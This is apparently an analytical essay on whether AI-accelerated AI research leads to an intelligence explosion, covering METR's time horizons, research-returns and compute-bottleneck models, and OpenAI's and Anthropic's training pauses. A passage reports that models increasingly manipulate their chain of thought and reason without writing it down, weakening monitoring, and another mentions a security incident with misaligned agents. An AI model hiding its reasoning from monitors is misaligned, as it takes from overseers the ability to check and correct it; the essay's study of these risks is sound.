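When METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks near its 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50% horizon of a month might therefore be dependable for some kinds of project and useless for others, so a company couldn't assume it had an even chance of success on any given month-long task.

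The most doubtful assumption is that the trend applies to real research. METR's original tasks are self-contained and well specified, and the people it timed were skilled but new to the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. OpenAI's agents succeed without help on 46% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on its staff's work is probably between two and three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

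In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this gap is a reason to distrust the forecasts altogether. He estimates that the horizon on real work at 80% reliability is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart to the same models gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer. He found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

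Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate how long agents can be left alone with ordinary work. But an 80% success threshold is hard to meet on tasks not selected for a benchmark. If 15% of the tasks that staff delegate are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Growth in task length looks much faster at a lower threshold. By a rough extrapolation from OpenAI's success rates, the length of task on which its agents succeed 35% of the time rose from about two hours in March to six in October, doubling roughly every four months.

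If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was two and a half hours in October 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 65 hours, or eight working days, in March 2028 and a month that August. Exponential growth closes even a large gap quickly, so someone who accepts Naam's criticism of the level but not of the growth rate should expect the date to come about a year later. Someone who accepts both criticisms should expect OpenAI's agents to need help with month-long projects well after March 2028.

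A system that can handle longer tasks may still be unable to handle open-ended ones. OpenAI could meet a goal that requires only "human supervision" with a system that works for a month on a question that a person chose. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days but stopped exploring within hours. A longer time horizon helps only if models also learn when an idea is worth another try.

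## Whether a doubled pace would keep accelerating

AI can speed up research without completing whole projects on its own. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before, though the measured figure of 1.9 is uncertain and AI is probably not the only cause. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, better models would arrive sooner, but an intelligence explosion would require each gain to make the next one come faster.

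### How much faster researchers must be working

In a post on METR's findings, Cotra argues that a doubled pace of progress means AI has sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. AI helps researchers find better algorithms but doesn't give the company more chips, so if compute keeps growing at its usual rate, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms.

Suppose that compute normally supplies a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, and that algorithms now improve *x* times as fast as they used to. Total progress doubles when

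*s* + (1 − *s*)*x* = 2, so *x* = (2 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

Algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast if compute supplies a third of normal growth, and 3 times as fast if it supplies half. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 times because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and combines them in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

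research effort = labour^½ × experiment compute^½.

With the same compute, twice as much labour gives only about 1.4 times as much research effort. Doubling the effort takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra therefore converts a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms into a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

These numbers depend only weakly on the equal weights. A model by Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, which changes the range to about 3.5 to 7.4. Counting only the part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI also lowers the uplift. A progress multiplier of 1.7 implies an uplift of 4.2 if compute supplies a third of normal growth, and 5.8 if it supplies half.

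Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. At the new pace they are no longer enough, so AI's contribution has to grow just to keep progress from slowing. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain, though it is close to the 12 in the informal polls of Anthropic's staff.

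Suppose, using Aschenbrenner's figures, that a company's research staff normally grows tenfold in four years and its experiment compute tenfold in two. Under the equal-weights formula, labour would have to grow tenfold every year to keep algorithmic progress at twice its old rate. No company can hire that fast, so AI's contribution would have to keep growing. If AI made researchers much more productive but then stopped improving, progress would jump and then gradually slow down again.

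### Why the gains might compound

Cotra considers it a reasonable default that better models will speed up researchers more and more. The researchers would then produce the next models sooner, and those models would speed them up further. If the acceleration compounds this way, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the loop could fail if ideas get harder to find faster than AI's help grows, or if extra labour achieves little without more compute for experiments.

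Linch (2026) makes a similar but simpler case in a blog post, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. Linch sees no strong reason to think that research will stop accelerating, and suggests that a doubling this year could become a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up. But the acceleration is only about a year old, so a lack of reasons to expect a slowdown is not much evidence that it will continue.

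Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently increased AI's contribution to research by a larger factor than the point before. Extending this trend puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in December 2027 if staff have accurately reported how much AI helps them, or in July if all the meaningful speed-up came in the past year. Like their other extrapolations, this one relies on evidence about a single company.

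Tom Davidson, who has written several papers on intelligence explosions, draws a more cautious conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply for each:

- More capable models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in capabilities seems to have brought a large rise in labour.
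- More labour produces more research effort. This also looks stronger, but compute could still become a bottleneck.
- More effort produces more capable models. This looks slightly stronger, because some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

Davidson points out that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration can't dismiss it. If progress sped up without much help from AI, research effort must be more productive than they thought, which strengthens the last stage instead of the first. This is a good reply to someone who accepts the measurement but rejects METR's explanation. It is less persuasive if the extra progress came from one unusually productive method, because its gains may run out.

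Davidson treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow, which he thinks "could go either way". His reading seems better than Linch's, because a faster pace shows that the feedback loop has started, but not that each round will be stronger than the last.

### The returns to research

The usual way to judge whether the loop gets stronger is to compare the growth in research effort with the improvement it produces. Suppose automated researchers do all the work and the company's supply of chips stays fixed. Doubling the algorithms' efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. But the next doubling is harder to find, so the larger workforce may or may not find it sooner.

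Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort made so far doubles. If extra researchers are fully effective, then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

At *r* = 1, every doubling takes equally long, so progress is fast but doesn't accelerate. At 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, so progress slows. At 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the last. Explosive growth therefore requires *r* to be above 1, meaning that doubling the cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency.

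Aschenbrenner's rough calculation, in which a hundredfold gain in efficiency took a tenfold increase in staff, implies an *r* of 2. He left out experiment compute. If that grew a hundredfold over the same period and counts as much as labour, *r* falls to about 1.3, still above the threshold.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites newer estimates of *r* by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The paper concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

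By the formula above, ten doublings of efficiency, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take about as long as six doublings at the starting pace if *r* is 1.2, or three and a half if *r* is 1.9. But *r* may not stay constant, and it has to fall eventually because no algorithm can be infinitely efficient.

Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion through better software alone. In a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden modelled its size. Their model includes the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, the distance to the limits of efficiency and the waste from many researchers working in parallel. They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance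 that it would fit in more than ten. These are years of progress at recent rates, from compute and software combined, so even the smaller result would be a large acceleration. Aschenbrenner's scenario of a decade of algorithmic progress in a year is closer to the larger, less likely result.

These calculations assume that AI can do all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the case in which people still do some of it. In this model, better technology has two separate effects: each chip supplies more AI research, and fewer tasks need a person. The remaining human work limits the overall pace, much as in Amdahl's law, so an explosion depends on how quickly AI takes over those tasks as well as on how much more research each chip supplies. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about an explosion based only on efficiency, but not their expectation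 that people will keep finding new work that AI can't do.

### Whether experiment compute sets the limit

The model leaves out the compute needed to run experiments. The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that this compute would be a bottleneck, and James Bradbury had already raised that objection with Aschenbrenner. *Situational Awareness* concluded that neither this nor any other bottleneck would definitively slow progress.

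How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, they are complements and extra labour eventually stops helping. In the Cobb–Douglas function, σ is exactly 1.

If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weights, even infinitely many researchers could only double research effort with compute fixed. If σ is 0.8, they could raise it up to sixteenfold. A compute bottleneck can therefore still allow a very large acceleration.

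Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers are substitutes.

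The answer depended on whether the inputs included the amount of research compute or the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive.

| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
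| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All four, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ can't be negative, so they interpret the result of −0.10 as roughly zero. A value of zero would make labour and near-frontier experiments perfect complements, so extra researchers would be useless without more experiments. A software-only explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible. The result of 2.58 would instead allow an explosion if the returns to research were high enough.

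Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, all from before agents were widely used. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also less robust than they suggest. They call the results in the last row qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the crucial value of 1, though it is too close to 1 to tell the two apart.

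Continued acceleration may depend on whether small experiments can replace large ones. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) answers the compute objection by noting that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. But in their second version, Whitfill and Wu assume that this doesn't help, because the same improvements also increase the size of the models that the experiments have to match. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that, judging by the limited data available, there would be no software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must.

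This question is a problem for anyone who accepts Cotra's arithmetic and also expects an explosion. Under the equal-weights formula, labour has only half the influence on research effort, so if experiments keep needing as much compute, *r* has to be above 2, rather than 1, for software alone to cause runaway growth. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below 2. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, the threshold goes back to 1 and all of those estimates are above it.

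Companies also keep buying chips, which could produce a faster pace without an explosion. Suppose that AI does all the research labour, experiments get no cheaper, and compute grows by *c* orders of magnitude a year. The number of automated researchers then grows with both algorithms and chips, while experiments grow only with chips. In the long run, algorithms improve by *g* orders of magnitude a year, where

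*g* = *r*(*g*/2 + *c*), so *g* = *rc* / (1 − *r*/2).

With Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year for compute growth, an *r* of 1.2 makes total progress about twice as fast as his trend. An *r* of 1.5 makes it 3.5 times as fast, and 1.9 makes it almost 20 times as fast. Within the range of current estimates for *r*, this simple model gives results from a permanent doubling to something that would feel like an explosion, so choosing a central value can't settle the argument about an explosion.

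### What Anthropic's acceleration says about bottlenecks

METR's assessment gives the first direct evidence from a company whose researchers have had a large uplift. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

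There are several places for a bottleneck to appear. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four inputs that could run short:

- human labour, if agents can do only some parts of the research
- compute for experiments
- compute for running the AI researchers themselves
- compute for training more capable models.

METR had access to more of the relevant records than any other outsider, so its failure to find a bottleneck is some evidence that none exists. But the finding covers only one year, and a company can accelerate for a year before it runs into a limit. METR also considered much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, so the finding does not prove that there is no bottleneck.

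Davidson argues that the acceleration has already ruled out the strongest views about bottlenecks. If AI caused the acceleration, the arithmetic supports him. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double algorithmic progress, but doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. However, a σ of 0.8 is compatible with everything METR observed and would create a bottleneck only later, which Davidson considers the most plausible kind. He adds that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers might not find them without bigger training runs.

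His argument assumes that the growth of experiment compute hasn't sped up, which Tadepalli (2026) disputes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips, since untested ideas are worth little. Tadepalli argues that allowing for faster compute growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

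Under Greenblatt's weights, a company that triples both its research labour and its experiment compute makes software progress three times as fast. Tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast, so labour accounts for about 40% of the increase. If something like this happened at Anthropic, the acceleration is much weaker evidence of how far researchers can get without extra compute, and it is consistent with the strong bottleneck views.

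Tadepalli infers the extra compute partly from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument gives reason to doubt METR's figure of 80% but doesn't establish a different one. Anthropic certainly has more chips to give its researchers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. But fast growth since 2023 doesn't explain why progress sped up in late 2025, unless the share of compute going to experiments also rose.

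OpenAI's experience fits a compute limit somewhat better, because the number of experiments per researcher there has nearly levelled off, as Grendel1209 noted. A shortage of compute is only one possible reason for that.

### Three paths through 2027

To show how these views differ over a single year, the table compares three possible paths from January 2027. Pace is measured in years of past progress per calendar year, where one year of past progress is what Anthropic gained in a typical year before October 2025. In the first path, the recent doubling was a one-off and the pace stays at 2. In the second, the pace rises to 3 and stays there. In the third, the pace starts at 2 and doubles again with every two years' worth of progress. This is loosely what happened in the year to October 2026, when Anthropic gained about two years' worth of progress and its pace roughly doubled.

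| Path | Gained by end of June | Gained by end of December | Pace at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off doubling | 1 year | 2 years | 2 times normal |
| Steady 3x | 1.5 years | 3 years | 3 times normal |
| Runaway | 1.2 years | 3.4 years | 6.5 times normal |

The runaway path makes only slightly more progress than the steady one during 2027, but by December it is more than twice as fast. If it continued, the formula would reach an infinite pace in June 2028. Physical limits would take effect before then, so the date marks only when the simple model stops making sense. If the pace doubled with every one year's worth of progress instead of every two, that point would come in September 2027. This small change in one assumption separates Cotra's naive extrapolation from a forecast that puts most of the explosion in 2028.

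Progress would be unusually fast even if the pace did not keep accelerating. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study that surveyed forecasters, defined a threefold acceleration as two years in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if the gains never compound, and doubts that society could handle that. Linch writes that even with a one-off doubling, reasonable extrapolations put AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field as early as 2028 or 2029.

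Experts still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In a November podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance of an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil put it at around 20%, although his median date for full automation is 2040. Whitfill and Wu report that a 2024 survey Erdil co-wrote found that the returns to research might be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence was mixed.

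METR's index may not quickly show which of the three paths Anthropic is on. The confidence interval around its estimate of the past year's pace covers most of the gap between a doubling and a tripling. Halfway through 2027, the runaway path would be slightly behind the steady one. Comparing Anthropic's gains in the two halves of the year would be more informative. On the runaway path, the second-half gain would be about 1.8 times the first-half gain, while on the other two paths the gains would be equal.

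## Whether the companies will slow the work down

All three paths through 2027 and the *AI 2027* forecasters' dates assume that the leading companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training, and their leaders called for the whole industry to slow down. But the steps the two companies had taken by early December were brief and left most of their research running.

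### OpenAI's pauses and where the chips went

After a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in July and August on the latest models it intended to release. When it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September.

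On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its unreleased model, might be good enough at hacking to count as a critical risk under its safety rules. It required stricter security for work with Astra, which delayed much of that work. The computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing went to work on other models.

Pausing one model therefore affects which models a company works on much more than how much research it does. Chips are expensive to leave idle, and researchers can often test an idea on an older model and apply it to the restricted one later. OpenAI may still have kept less than 85% of the progress it would have made, because some questions need the most capable model and part of the redirected computing may have gone to safety work. The restrictions also didn't keep Astra from customers for long. Kahn notes that OpenAI began to roll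 it out days before it announced the research intern on 6 September.

Permanent safeguards could slow research for longer than a pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing needed to run them. If every experiment needed that much extra computing, the same chips would run about 17% fewer experiments, and research effort would fall by about 9% under the equal-weights formula that Cotra uses. The real effect is probably smaller, because OpenAI requires this monitoring mainly when its most capable models use tools.

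### Why OpenAI's chief scientist wants a slowdown

In June, OpenAI called for an international body able to slow AI development. In September it acknowledged, in a passage Kahn quotes, that it did not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's main way of checking whether its models have learned to behave well is becoming less reliable. The company reads their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. It avoids training the models on how this reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

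Pachocki concluded that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped it would become common for companies to slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

He also expected confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. The economic models of an intelligence explosion include researchers, chips and ideas, but not this bottleneck. A company could have plenty of all three and still decide that it couldn't safely train the next model. But this bottleneck only slows a company that takes it seriously, and so far each company mostly judges for itself whether its evidence of safety is good enough.

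Altman similarly told the UN Security Council that developers should put off training models unless they could make an extremely strong case for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The two positions are compatible, but they leave open what OpenAI would do if its case were only fairly strong.

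### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the incident at OpenAI had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

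Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to study. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. He wanted first to have outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

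In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require a company to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He suggested that the wait start at 60 to 90 days. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wanted to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

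He announced three steps that Anthropic was taking on its own:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.
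- It has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The pause in releases is the least relevant to an intelligence explosion, because Anthropic loses sales but its own researchers can keep using the unreleased models.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to move its chips to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check whether the pause is real, but nobody outside the company has published such a check yet.

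### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its researchers can keep finding better methods and use them when the training run starts, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been. The main loss is the extra help the new model would have given them during those six weeks.

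A rough calculation shows how small that loss can be. If the new model makes research faster by a fraction *s*, then

delay to research = 42 days × *s* / (1 + *s*).

The delay is a little over two days for a model that makes research 6% faster, and a week for one that makes it 20% faster. The AI Futures Project thinks its estimate is slightly too low. But even a week is much less than six weeks, and nothing in Anthropic's announcement suggests that the rest of its research will stop.

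The 14-day waiting period is shorter but should matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. It also delays research more as models improve. If a new model would double the pace of research, each wait causes a seven-day delay by the same formula. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model for their own estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

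| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher; about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

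The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same forecasting model, in which the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic had less than a 4% chance. The exact numbers of days therefore deserve little trust. The reason for the small delays is more convincing. While a company waits to use its newest AI model, it can continue its research with the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

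The estimates also assume a stricter rule than the one Anthropic has adopted. Lifland's figures for the longer wait apply that wait to every incremental improvement, while Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. The rule also doesn't cover safety research. Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with progress on capabilities, so Anthropic will have to decide how to classify a lot of research that could count as both safety and capabilities work.

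Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic could lose its lead over OpenAI in six weeks while the delay barely changes when the first dangerous system arrives, especially if other companies don't slow down too.

None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day offer inadequate. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if each one stopped all research. For comparison, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a July proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until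 2040.

### The case for continuing

Pachocki's strongest argument for quickly training smarter models is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI of their own, because other people's AI will attack computer systems and may help to engineer pathogens. He also hopes that automated researchers will make progress on alignment. Past advances support that hope to some extent, since chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when companies built reasoning models.

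Kahn calls the argument circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We must not be frightened by Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI", 2026), asks how OpenAI can rely on an automated researcher that it can't monitor. The argument isn't necessarily circular, because researchers could use a model they understand fairly well to help align a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process. But each step requires a reliable way to check the result, and Pachocki says that OpenAI's main method is getting worse.

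Safety research doesn't require capabilities research to continue at full speed, either. When OpenAI moved Astra work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment. During Anthropic's waiting period, safety researchers can use a new model while capabilities researchers wait. Lifland doubts that researchers could align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI's help.

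Competition is the other main reason to continue. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that if AI had an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead, but only 60% with someone else ahead, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. But every company can reason this way about its rivals, and Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race.

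*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. An agreement could be hard to reach. The Huxiu commentary argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that international safety standards would write the leaders' advantage into law.

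Lifland agrees that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan answers the argument against a permanent unilateral pause, but it works only if the US can tell early enough that negotiations have failed.

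He would also rather limit the computing used for AI R&D than block particular models. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this, because a limit on all research computing would prevent a company from moving its chips to another model. Someone would still have to verify how each company used its chips.

### The target dates

By 5 December, neither company had announced a later target date because of these measures. OpenAI repeated its March 2028 target in September, after the summer's pauses. Anthropic has no dated target for an automated AI researcher, so only the schedule for its next model has changed.

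Pachocki wants to use the automated researcher for alignment, so OpenAI could slow other work for safety reasons and still want the researcher on time.
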